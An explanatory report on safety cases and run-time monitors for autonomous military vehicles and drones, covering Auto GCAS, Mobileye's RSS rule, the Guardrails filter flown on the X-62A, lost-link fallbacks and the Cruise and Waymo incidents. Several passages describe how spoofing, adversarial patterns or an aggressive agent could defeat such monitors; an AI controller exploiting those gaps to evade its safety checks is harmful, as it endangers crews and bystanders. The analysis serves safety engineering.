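The next step is to examine every command and report that passes between the people and machines. Each can be unsafe in four ways: it is sent when it shouldn't be, not sent when it should be, sent too early or too late, or kept up for too long or too short a time. For example, if the lead aircraft sends a wrong position, the wingman may turn into it. The team therefore required both aircraft to check that the position is plausible, and the wingman to follow a contingency plan if the error is too large.

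The method also revealed a problem that can occur even when no part has failed. The crew may have to redraw the boundary of the test area in flight. If they draw it too close to the jet, the jet can't avoid crossing it, however well its software works. The team decided that the crew's controls should check a new boundary, and warn the pilot if necessary, before sending it to the software.

Besides the strict constraints, the team wrote softer ones, for conditions that become dangerous only if they last. One concerns the gap between the wingman's nose and the lead aircraft's tail:

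gap = distance × cos(angle off the tail) − length of each aircraft behind or ahead of its reference point

Within 500 feet, the gap should be at least 50 feet. With 25 feet allowed for each aircraft, a wingman 120 feet away and 30 degrees off the tail has a gap of 54 feet, which meets the minimum. At 45 degrees the gap is only 35 feet, which is too small. Training pushes the network to stay within such limits, but the monitor doesn't enforce them, and a safety pilot decides whether to step in.

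The analysis doesn't transfer directly to a CCA, mainly because it relies on that pilot to take over if the monitor fails, other traffic comes near or anything unforeseen happens. The team also assumed daylight, good weather, two aircraft and no enemy. Hobbs and colleagues describe their work as a safety analysis for one flight test and say that an operational system would need more. Their list of causes already includes loss of satellite navigation, loss of communications and a hostile takeover of the aircraft, which are rare in a test but which an enemy would try to bring about all at once.

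### Safety against mission success

Aviation engineers define safety as the "state in which risk is acceptable" (Fenn et al.). Which risks are acceptable depends on the alternatives. A robotaxi that waits ten seconds too long at a junction annoys its passenger, but a CCA that turns away whenever another aircraft comes near can't protect the bomber it is escorting, which may be shot down.

Designers of crewed fighters already weigh preventing collisions against the mission. The F-16 has an automatic system that pulls the jet up before it hits the ground. According to Hobbs and Li, its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and Li also argue that crews need to be able to change how much risk such a system tolerates from one mission to the next.

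Suppose a crewed supply vehicle has to cross ten kilometres of road within range of enemy drones. At 10 mph it is exposed for 37 minutes, and at 30 mph for about 12:

| Chance per trip | At 10 mph | At 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fire hits the vehicle | 6% | 2% |
| A crash injures the crew | 0.1% | 1% |
| The vehicle injures a bystander | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Driving fast makes a crash ten times as likely but roughly halves the total risk to the crew, from 6.1% to 3%, so a sensible commander would order the higher speed. In peacetime the risk from enemy attack (the first row) is zero, so the commander should order 10 mph.

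The bystanders gain nothing from this trade-off. Their risk rises tenfold, and neither they nor anyone representing them takes part in the decision. The law doesn't relax their protection in proportion to the danger. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, which include troop and vehicle movements as well as attacks.

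The case for speed is also weaker when nobody is aboard. Protecting a crew can justify some extra risk to people along the road, but protecting an uncrewed vehicle and its cargo justifies much less, unless soldiers will die without the ammunition it carries. Uncrewed vehicles should therefore often drive more cautiously near civilians than crewed ones.

The army's own infantry benefit if the vehicle arrives, and they have accepted danger from the enemy but not the danger of being run over by their own equipment. If that happens once or twice, they may refuse to walk near the vehicle. Most of a vehicle's life is also spent in training, when there is no enemy threat to justify the danger. A safety case can allow for this by setting separate limits on the risk to the mission, the army's own troops and bystanders, and by letting a commander in wartime relax only the mission limit.

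### Which armed forces use safety cases

Britain is the clearest example of a country that requires safety cases. Its defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, calls for them for military systems in general, and its military aviation regulator requires one for each type of aircraft, with or without a pilot, so autonomous systems need them too. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, adds duties specific to AI. It applies throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. It doesn't settle technical questions such as how to estimate a neural network's failure rate.

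The United States has no general requirement for a safety case for autonomous weapons or vehicles, and relies mainly on hazard ratings and risk acceptance. Some American researchers use safety cases anyway. Hobbs and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Air Force Research Laboratory, planned to turn their hazard analysis into an assurance case, which is much the same as a safety case. The Army's squad-vehicle project is linked to the car industry's version through Edge Case Research, which Scout AI chose to validate its system. Philip Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, co-founded Edge Case Research. The two companies don't appear to have published their safety argument.

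In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died, even though the aircraft had a safety case. An independent review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An autonomous jet won't have decades of flying behind it, but its makers will have just as much reason to assume it is safe. Independent assessors can counter this only if they have the time, access and expertise to look for what the safety case leaves out, and the Pentagon has just cut the staff of its independent test office.

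## Software monitors that override an unverified controller

Engineers who can't verify a neural network can still limit its actions. Run-time assurance puts simpler, better-verified software between the network and the machine's controls. It has four parts: an unverified controller that carries out the mission, a monitor that checks for danger, a verified backup controller used only to keep the machine safe, and a rule for switching between the two controllers.

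This approach is most attractive for software that changes often. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) that the monitor doesn't become harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the controller changes. In principle, an air force could replace a jet's mission software overnight and keep all its evidence that the monitor works.

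### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-proven example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on the F-16 in autumn 2014. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, who may pass out in a hard turn or become disoriented and fly a working aircraft into the ground.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre now. The manoeuvre is always to roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g. The software compares the predicted path with a stored map of terrain heights, plus a safety buffer. If the path would touch the buffered terrain, Auto GCAS takes the controls, flies the manoeuvre, and returns control once the jet will clear the ground.

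The designers also had to stop the system from acting too early, because pilots often fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Suppose an F-16 dives at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second (560 mph). The height it loses while pulling up is roughly:

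height lost = v² × (1 − cos θ) / ((n − 1) × g)

where v is speed, θ the dive angle, n the pull in g and g the acceleration of gravity. At 5 g the jet loses about 470 metres, and in 1.5 seconds it descends another 265. The recovery should therefore start at about 730 metres (2,400 feet), or higher if the jet has to roll level first.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and Li say that by late 2023 the system had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, and that it contains no machine learning.

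Much of the engineering went into cases where the system must not intervene. It doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the jet is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if a part it depends on has failed. Pilots can switch it off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

This record is weaker evidence for a monitor that supervises a neural network, because F-16 pilots rarely fly into the ground. Suppose a monitor stops 98% of the dives that would otherwise end in a crash. If a pilot makes such a mistake once in 50,000 flight hours, the jet crashes once in 2.5 million hours, but if a network makes it once in 100 hours, the jet crashes once in 5,000 hours. That is 20 times the rate allowed by a target of one accident per 100,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues similarly write that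 run-time assurance can't replace all confidence in the main controller.

### The car's following-distance rule

A monitor has to act before the machine breaks a limit. A car moving at 100 mph toward a wall two feet away hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. The monitor must therefore keep the car out of every state from which a crash is unavoidable.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, applies this idea to traffic. It consists of mathematical rules that software can use to check a planner's commands. The rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap:

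gap = v_r × t + ½ × a × t² + (v_r + a × t)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

Here v_r is the rear vehicle's speed and v_f is the front vehicle's. The rear vehicle takes time t to respond, might accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_r or harder. The front vehicle brakes no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of half a second, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then about 40 metres. With that gap, the rear vehicle stops in time even if the front driver brakes as hard as possible.

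If the front vehicle hits a mine and stops dead, it no longer travels 25 metres while braking, so the last term disappears. The rear vehicle needs 65 metres to stop and has 40, so it hits the wreck at about 14 metres per second (32 mph). The rule worked as designed, but its assumption about the front vehicle's brakes was wrong.

| What RSS assumes | How an enemy breaks the assumption |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead slows no faster than its brakes allow | A mine or missile stops it at once |
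| Vehicles alongside limit their sideways movement and keep a safe distance | A driver rams the vehicle on purpose |
| Other drivers usually respect the right of way | A driver blocks the road because the automated vehicle will give way |
| People who emerge from behind an obstacle move at a reasonable speed | An attacker waits behind the obstacle and rushes out |

An army could fix the braking assumption by using the 65-metre gap, and convoys under threat often spread out that far anyway, but no finite gap prevents ramming. RSS also aims only to keep the automated vehicle from causing collisions, not from being in them. That distinction matters to insurers and courts, but it doesn't protect a crew whose vehicle is rammed while driving correctly.

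Auto GCAS is easier to trust because the terrain it avoids doesn't move. Systems that prevent collisions between aircraft are closer to RSS, because both have to make assumptions about what the other pilot or driver will do.

### How Guardrails blends commands

Auto GCAS takes over completely when it acts. Newer monitors, called safety filters, change a command only as much as safety requires. Many use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows a command only if:

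rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the machine may use up its remaining margin. If h is the distance to a boundary and α is 0.1 per second, a vehicle may approach at up to 400 metres per second when it is 4,000 metres away, but only 100 when it is 1,000 metres away. If a command would break the rule, the filter normally replaces it with the closest command that follows it.

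Distance alone is a bad choice of h for a jet. This rule would let a jet fly straight at the boundary at 200 metres per second until it was 2,000 metres away, which may be too close for it to turn in time. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) construct better functions that account for how an aircraft rolls and turns. They tested their filter only in simulation, and it did not formally allow for limits on the controls. They warn that simply capping the commands at what the aircraft can do would lose the mathematical guarantee of safety.

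Guardrails is a safety filter that flew on the Air Force's X-62A in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes its backup manoeuvre, which accounts for the jet's limits from the start. The software repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it began the manoeuvre now. The current state is safe if the jet would stay within every limit along that path and finish somewhere it could remain safe. States that pass this test make up the "implicit safe set", so called because the software checks states one at a time instead of mapping the whole set. The value of h is the smallest margin along the predicted path, including the margin at its end.

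Guardrails then mixes the two sets of commands:

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = exp(−β × max(0, h))

where u is the command that the jet receives and β sets how sharply the backup's share grows as the margin shrinks. Suppose β is 1, the pilot asks to roll towards a boundary at 30 degrees per second, and the backup asks to roll away from it at 20:

| Margin h | Backup's share λ | Resulting roll |
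|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 28 degrees per second towards the boundary |
| 1 | 37% | 12 degrees per second towards it |
| 0.5 | 61% | Almost none |
| 0 | 100% | 20 degrees per second away from it |

The pilot feels gradually increasing resistance instead of a sudden takeover. The method also needs less computation than most safety filters because it doesn't search for the closest safe command.

The backup manoeuvre on the X-62A was a level turn through 180 degrees. Its size follows from speed v and bank angle φ:

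radius = v² / (g × tan φ)

time for a half-turn = π × radius / v

A jet flying at 200 metres per second (450 mph) and banked at 60 degrees turns with a radius of about 2.4 kilometres and takes about 37 seconds to complete a half-turn. If it is heading straight at a boundary, it must start the turn at least 2.4 kilometres away, plus up to 200 metres for every second it spends rolling into the turn. A full half-turn also moves the jet 4.7 kilometres sideways, which would be a problem in a narrow corridor.

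### What the Guardrails flights tested

The Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. The software completed all 14 test points over five flights. Pilots tried to break its limits, which were 0.2 to 4 g, a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and a geofence, or boundary on the map. In one test, a pilot kept trying to break several of these limits for ten minutes. Singletary and colleagues believe these were the first flights of a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

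The jet stayed within the altitude limits and the geofence but exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced the g limits by capping the commanded g, but the jet's actual g overshot the command because its controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. A lower cap would probably have prevented this.

The blending also made the jet bob gently up and down when a pilot kept pushing towards the floor, as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more authority near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. The team kept the pilot's share, a choice that would matter less on a jet with no pilot.

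The tests have several limitations:

- A human pilot, not an AI agent, flew every test. The X-62A can fly under AI control, so it would be possible to repeat them with an agent. An agent might change its commands much faster than a pilot, and the filter could put it in situations it never met in training.
- The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model with no wind and an angle of attack of zero. (The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.) A steady wind of 20 metres per second towards the geofence would push the jet about 370 metres closer to it during the first half of the backup turn.
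- Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. An aggressive agent could otherwise respect every other limit until the jet was dangerously slow.
- Even if the 14 test points had been independent random trials, 14 successes would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 19%. They were neither random nor independent, because the team picked the situations and several were similar.

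Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that sells such safety software, so an independent test would be useful. The flights are still good evidence that a blended monitor can work on a real fighter at flight speeds. Pilots trying to break a limit probably test the monitor harder than routine flying would.

### The X-62A's safety trips

When AI agents flew the X-62A in dogfights, the jet used a simpler kind of monitor called safety trips, which are preset limits. On research aircraft of this type, crossing a limit normally disconnects the experimental software and returns the jet to its ordinary flight controls and a safety pilot. The trips do not depend on how the agent works, so engineers can replace the agent without changing them.

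This allowed very fast testing. In December 2022, two teams flew agents for different kinds of air combat, sometimes within hours of each other, and engineers switched between the agents in minutes. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that his team could also refly updated agents within hours without airworthiness or safety issues.

Guardrails can act within the limits that set off a trip. One purpose of the test jet's g limit was to prevent trips, because a trip interrupts the test, while a blended command lets it continue. This combination suits a research aircraft well, but a CCA has nobody aboard to take control after a trip. Its backup must be able to keep the jet flying by itself, perhaps for the rest of the flight home.

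### ASTM F3269 and its place in certification

Run-time assurance has a civil standard, ASTM F3269, for uncrewed aircraft that contain functions too complex to verify by ordinary means. The American standards body ASTM published it in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Hobbs and Li describe the two editions as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. They also consider run-time assurance the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

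The standard covers designs with several backups, for example one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of closed airspace. Hobbs and colleagues write that the revised edition also allows filters, which change commands instead of switching to a backup. An air force could start from either edition, but following it would not show that a particular jet's limits are right.

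Aviation practice can allow a Level C function to run under a Level A monitor and backup. Fenn and colleagues set three conditions for doing this with AI: the AI function must actually reach Level C, the monitor must correctly detect every AI failure under all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Engineers can meet the third condition by keeping the AI and the monitor separate, but Fenn and colleagues doubt that the first two are feasible for AI.

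The draft standard ED-324 may help meet the Level C requirement, but not for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which its first issue does not cover.

### Monitors in combat

Enemies can attack the information a monitor relies on. Suppose spoofing makes a jet appear three kilometres further from a border than it is. When the monitor calculates that 2.4 kilometres remain and starts the turn, the jet is already 600 metres across. An enemy could also make the jet appear closer to the border than it is, so that the monitor turns it away from airspace it is allowed to use.

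Monitors can check whether incoming data look reasonable, which should catch a sudden three-kilometre jump in position but may miss a slow drift. Jamming is easier to cope with because the monitor can add the expected navigation error to its margin. The inertial sensors in the earlier example built up an error of 180 metres in ten minutes, which is small compared with a 2.4-kilometre turn.

The backup also has to be safe under fire. A level turn at constant bank for 37 seconds makes a fighter's flight path very predictable. Pulling up from low altitude can be just as bad, because it may expose a jet hidden behind hills to enemy radar. Some systems choose among several manoeuvres, often by waiting until only one would still work. The F-16's system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. A combat version could rule out manoeuvres that expose the jet to known missiles, but information about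 where missiles are is much less reliable than a map of hills.

The monitor's limits could also rule out useful tactics. At 200 metres per second, a level turn at 4 g has a radius of about 1,050 metres, while one at 9 g has a radius of about 460 metres. An uncrewed jet with the limit from the Guardrails tests would be at a serious disadvantage against a fighter that can turn at 9 g. The Air Force could raise the limit to what the airframe can bear, since there is no pilot on board who might pass out. Choosing a minimum distance from other aircraft would be harder, because a distance that is comfortable in training might prevent an attack.

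Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system of separate monitors that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. If a jet is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, the system pulls up first and may cross the fence. That is the right choice over a test range. Near the border of a neutral country, officials might prefer to lose an uncrewed jet rather than let it cross, but they would have to decide this before engineers built the system.

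### A monitor for learned perception

Auto GCAS and Guardrails use quantities that ordinary sensors measure well, such as height, speed and bank angle. A monitor meant to stop a vehicle from running over a soldier must first detect the soldier. The vehicle uses a neural network to detect people because nobody could write simple rules for recognising them in grass, and the same difficulty applies to the monitor.

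Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs themselves use machine learning, as Fenn and colleagues point out. Such a monitor compares a new image with the training data and warns if it looks too different, but engineers then have to verify a second network. A network can also fail on an image that looks ordinary, and an adversarial pattern may be designed to cause such a failure.

A second neural network can still help as a monitor if its mistakes differ from the main detector's. Suppose the detector misses 1% of soldiers lying in grass and the monitor misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.05%. But if the monitor misses 80% of those the detector misses, perhaps because dust hides them from both, the combined rate is 0.8%, only slightly better than the detector's 1% alone. An enemy who lays smoke will make both networks fail together more often.

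False alarms also matter. If the monitor checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it needlessly stops the vehicle about every 17 minutes.

Engineers have tried several ways to avoid a second network, and each solves part of the problem:

- **An independent sensor** can check for conditions in which the network is known to perform badly, such as darkness. This works if engineers know what those conditions are. One objection that Fenn and colleagues discuss is that the monitor's own perception will probably be less capable than the main system's.
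- **Larger boxes** around detected objects allow for errors in their position. With the right enlargement, researchers can prove that a box contains the whole object, but only if the network detected the object in the first place.
- **Worst-case values** can replace uncertain estimates. If the network is unsure how slippery the ground is, the monitor can assume the lowest plausible grip. This fails when the network is confident and wrong.

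Fenn and colleagues note that some of these schemes are circular, because the monitor needs perception it can trust in order to judge whether the perception is trustworthy. Cheap independent sensors are probably the most promising solution, at least for hazards the monitor can detect without having to recognise anything.

### What a tank could use

The nearest equivalent to Auto GCAS for a tank would be a speed governor that keeps the tank slow enough to stop within the ground its sensors have confirmed is clear. With a half-second delay and a grip of 0.3, the earlier stopping-distance formula gives a limit of about 21 mph for 20 metres of clear ground and 12 mph for 8 metres. The calculation is simple enough to verify, and the governor doesn't need to classify obstacles.

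Deciding what counts as clear is difficult. A simple monitor that detects only shapes will treat tall grass as an obstacle and stop the tank, even if a neural network has correctly classified the grass as passable. Such a monitor could undo most of the improvement that the Warthog robot gained from recognising what blocked its path. If engineers let the network overrule the monitor about grass, the monitor will no longer protect a soldier lying in the grass.

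Other hazards suit simple monitors better:

| Hazard | What the monitor measures | Backup | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling over | Tilt, speed and turn rate | Slow down and reduce the turn | A bank that collapses under the tank |
| Leaving a cleared lane | Position relative to the lane | Stop | A false or drifting position |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | Gap and closing speed | Brake | A vehicle that stops dead, unless the gap allows for it |
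| Hitting a friendly soldier | Distance to a radio tag that the soldier wears | Brake | Anyone without a working tag |

Stopping may be the worst choice under fire, so a commander might reasonably want a different fallback, such as reversing along the route just driven. The monitor would then have to check that no soldiers had moved in behind the vehicle.

Radio tags avoid much of the perception problem, since the monitor only has to measure a distance. They could work well in training, where most of a tank's driving takes place and everyone nearby can wear one. In combat, an enemy could jam the tags or use their signals to find the soldiers, and civilians would not have them.

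## Safe stops, lost links and human takeover of the controls

Most of the backups that suit a tank's monitors end in braking or stopping. A robotaxi that can't finish its trip does the same to reach its minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition", which no jet can meet in flight.

Even for a car, the best place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow shuttle with a damaged front lidar might stop at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, neither of which moves the vehicle out of the way of traffic.

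Stanford CIS (2022), a law school centre that studies technology, found a loophole in SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition. If the condition is whatever state a failing system can still reach, a car that can only stop in its own lane always succeeds. The centre would instead judge the stop by what a working driving system could have done with the same vehicle in the same place. By that standard, a car stranded in its lane by a broken driveshaft has succeeded. A car that stops in its lane because a deer destroyed the sensors it needs to find the shoulder has failed, even though stopping there may be the best it can do.

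Armies should use the stricter test. For a tank, the expected state might be "behind cover and clear of the lane other vehicles need", and any other stop would count against the software. The civilian rules may not require reports of such stops. In a proposed change to the new UN rules, SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that makers don't have to report a car that reaches its minimal risk condition but stops somewhere unsafe.

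### The Cruise car that moved too soon

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timeline from reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
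| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; braking at once would have avoided her |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its software recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw the car already pulling over |
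| 8.8 | It stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended early because a wheel slipped against the pedestrian's legs and the software detected a fault in the car's motion. The software still did not recognise that anyone was there, although the side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

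Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from the remote staff before moving again. A ten-second pause might well have prevented the dragging, because the staff connected within five seconds and had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet. He also notes that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk.

An armoured vehicle could make the same mistake. A blast can throw people to the ground beside it and damage its sensors at the same moment, so the software is least likely to have an accurate picture of its surroundings at the point where errors are most dangerous.

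California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. According to the investigation report in Cruise (2024), the state accused the company of failing to disclose the second movement. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the day after the accident.

### Waymo cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But their requests came in faster than the staff could handle them.

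Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. The company cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

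Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Officials told a city hearing in March that people had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand (Wang, 2026). A city supervisor pointed to video of fire engines and buses stuck behind them. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS notes that such a jam is hard to clear if the remote staff treat each car separately. A column of armoured vehicles in a single cleared lane could jam in the same way.

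The obvious remedy for each accident makes the other more likely, because Cruise's car needed human confirmation before moving and Waymo's cars requested it too often. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions without confirmation. This is sensible at junctions, where the software usually makes the right decision. It would have been the wrong fix for Cruise, whose software made a wrong decision with high confidence.

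The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo blames the backlog rather than lost connections, but a military unit should expect both problems at once.

### What replaces a stop in the air and under fire

The closest a jet can come to a minimal risk condition is to circle at a safe height, and it can't do that for long:

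circling time = (fuel left − fuel to get home − reserve) / fuel burned per minute

A jet with 1,200 kg of fuel left can circle for 25 minutes if it burns 20 kg a minute, needs 500 kg to get home and keeps a 200 kg reserve. After that it has to fly home, land elsewhere or crash in a place its owners have chosen, and it needs working flight autonomy to do any of these.

An armoured vehicle that stops under fire is easy to destroy, and if it survives, the enemy may capture it along with its weapons, radio keys and software. Aircraft can be captured too. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 spy drone, which it claimed to have taken control of electronically. American officials blamed a malfunction.

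A vehicle's best fallback depends on where it is. On a training range it should stop, but when the enemy is in sight it should perhaps retreat behind the last hill it passed. The planner could store a covered stopping point for each stretch of the route and update it as the vehicle moves, as pilots do with emergency airfields. This would be easy to add, but after a blast the vehicle might no longer be able to tell whether the way back was clear.

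### Four responses to a lost link

The software needs a rule for what to do when it can no longer reach its operator. It usually can't tell whether a hill is in the way, an enemy is jamming the signal or the operator's station has been destroyed. There are four basic responses:

| Response | Jet | Armoured vehicle | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies a stored route to a base | Backtracks to where the link last worked | A jammer can end the mission without firing, and the enemy may lie in wait on the route |
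| Loiter | Circles at a stored point | Halts, if possible under cover | A steady circle or a stationary hull is easy to hit |
| Continue | Carries out its last order | Drives on to its destination | The order may be out of date, and nobody can cancel it |
| Disable | Lands or crashes in an empty area | Shuts down and erases its keys | A short interruption can cost a working machine |

Any of these safeguards can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost the link to its operators in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return procedure, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control. A year earlier, operators had lost control of a Reaper drone, and an American fighter shot it down as it was about to leave Afghan airspace.

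Designers can combine the responses in a sequence. A jet might carry on for a minute, climb to look for a signal, circle for ten minutes and then go home. Climbing helps because hills and the curve of the Earth block most military radio signals. For an antenna near the ground, the longest possible range is roughly:

range in km ≈ 4.1 × √(height of the jet in metres)

A jet that loses its link can climb to regain it. At 1,000 metres it can reach a ground station about 130 km away, and at 4,000 metres it can reach twice as far, but climbing also exposes it to enemy radar over the same distance. A ground vehicle can backtrack to where it last had a signal, which works well if a hill blocked the signal but badly if the enemy has just started jamming the whole valley.

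What a vehicle does after losing its link should also depend on its mission. A jet on patrol can return to base with little loss. A truck carrying blood to a field hospital should probably continue. A vehicle ordered to drive through a village probably should not, because if the street filled with people, only the operator would find out, and the operator could not stop the vehicle. A commander can set this response before departure, after which no one may be able to control the machine's movement.

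### How often the Uran-9 lost its link

Russia's Uran-9 in Syria is one of the few cases with published figures from a war. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. A.P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at a Russian defence ministry institute, presented the figures at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. They are fairly credible, because a ministry researcher had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a Russian weapon.

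The Uran-9's average control range among low-rise buildings in Syria was only 300–500 metres. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) gives the same counts but a range of 33–54 metres, compared with a claimed range of 2.9 km. The article refers to high-rise buildings, which might explain part of the difference, but an almost tenfold gap looks more like a conversion or translation error.

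Neither account gives the number of missions or hours, so the 19 losses can't be turned into a rate. The accounts also don't give the cause of the failures or describe what the vehicle did during them. An hour and a half is a long time for a vehicle with a 30 mm cannon to be under no one's control, even if it stayed still.

The durations do help designers decide how long a vehicle should wait before treating the link as lost. A vehicle that waited one minute would have ignored the 17 short losses and reacted only to the two long ones. With a limit of a few seconds, it might have stopped or turned back as many as 19 times. But a vehicle may keep moving while it waits. In one minute, a vehicle at 10 metres per second travels 600 metres, and a jet at 200 metres per second travels 12 km.

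### Where a person can take over

People can intervene in the movement of these machines at five main points, and they have much more control at some than at others.

| Point of control | What the person sees | What they can change | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pilot's switch | The view from the cockpit and the instruments | Everything: the pilot turns the autonomy off and flies | Enough height, distance and time to recover |
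| Ground console | Data that the jet sends back | Turns mission autonomy on and gives it commands | The radio link, and working flight autonomy |
| Fighter pilot's orders | A cockpit display and the fighter's own sensors | The task, but not the stick and throttle | Matching radios, the drone's software and the pilot's attention |
| Remote driver | Delayed video from the vehicle's cameras | Steering, speed and brakes | A steady link that can carry video |
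| Emergency stop | Usually the vehicle itself, from nearby | Only whether it keeps moving | A button or short-range radio, and working brakes |

The safety pilot has the most direct control, and test teams plan flights so that the pilot can use it. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the X-62A limits experiments to a narrower range of speeds and manoeuvres than the jet can fly, which gives the pilot a margin for recovery. In Have Raider, a 2015 test programme, the pilot was the main protection against a collision. The jet's automatic system for avoiding other aircraft only recorded when it would have intervened.

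Chomsky's *General Atomics Aeronautical Systems conducts first semi-autonomous flight of YFQ-42A* describes a flight in which an operator turned on the Sidekick autonomy from a ground console and then sent it commands. The operator controlled the jet's tasks rather than flying it manually. If the operator switched Sidekick off, the jet would still need its flight autonomy to stay in the air.

A remote driver can replace the driving software completely but sees less than a crew would. A flat video image hides the depth of a ditch, and the driver can't feel a wheel start to slide. Of the ways a person can intervene, an emergency stop requires the least information. In DARPA's off-road trials, a safety operator followed the empty vehicles in a chase vehicle, close enough to see trouble. Following this closely isn't practical near an enemy, because it exposes a crew to the danger that the uncrewed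 vehicle was meant to spare them.

### An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A

In October 2026 the US Air Force tested a fighter pilot's role in directing a production-type CCA. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level instructions, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. According to ExecutiveGov, the pilot commanded only one drone and did not fly it directly.

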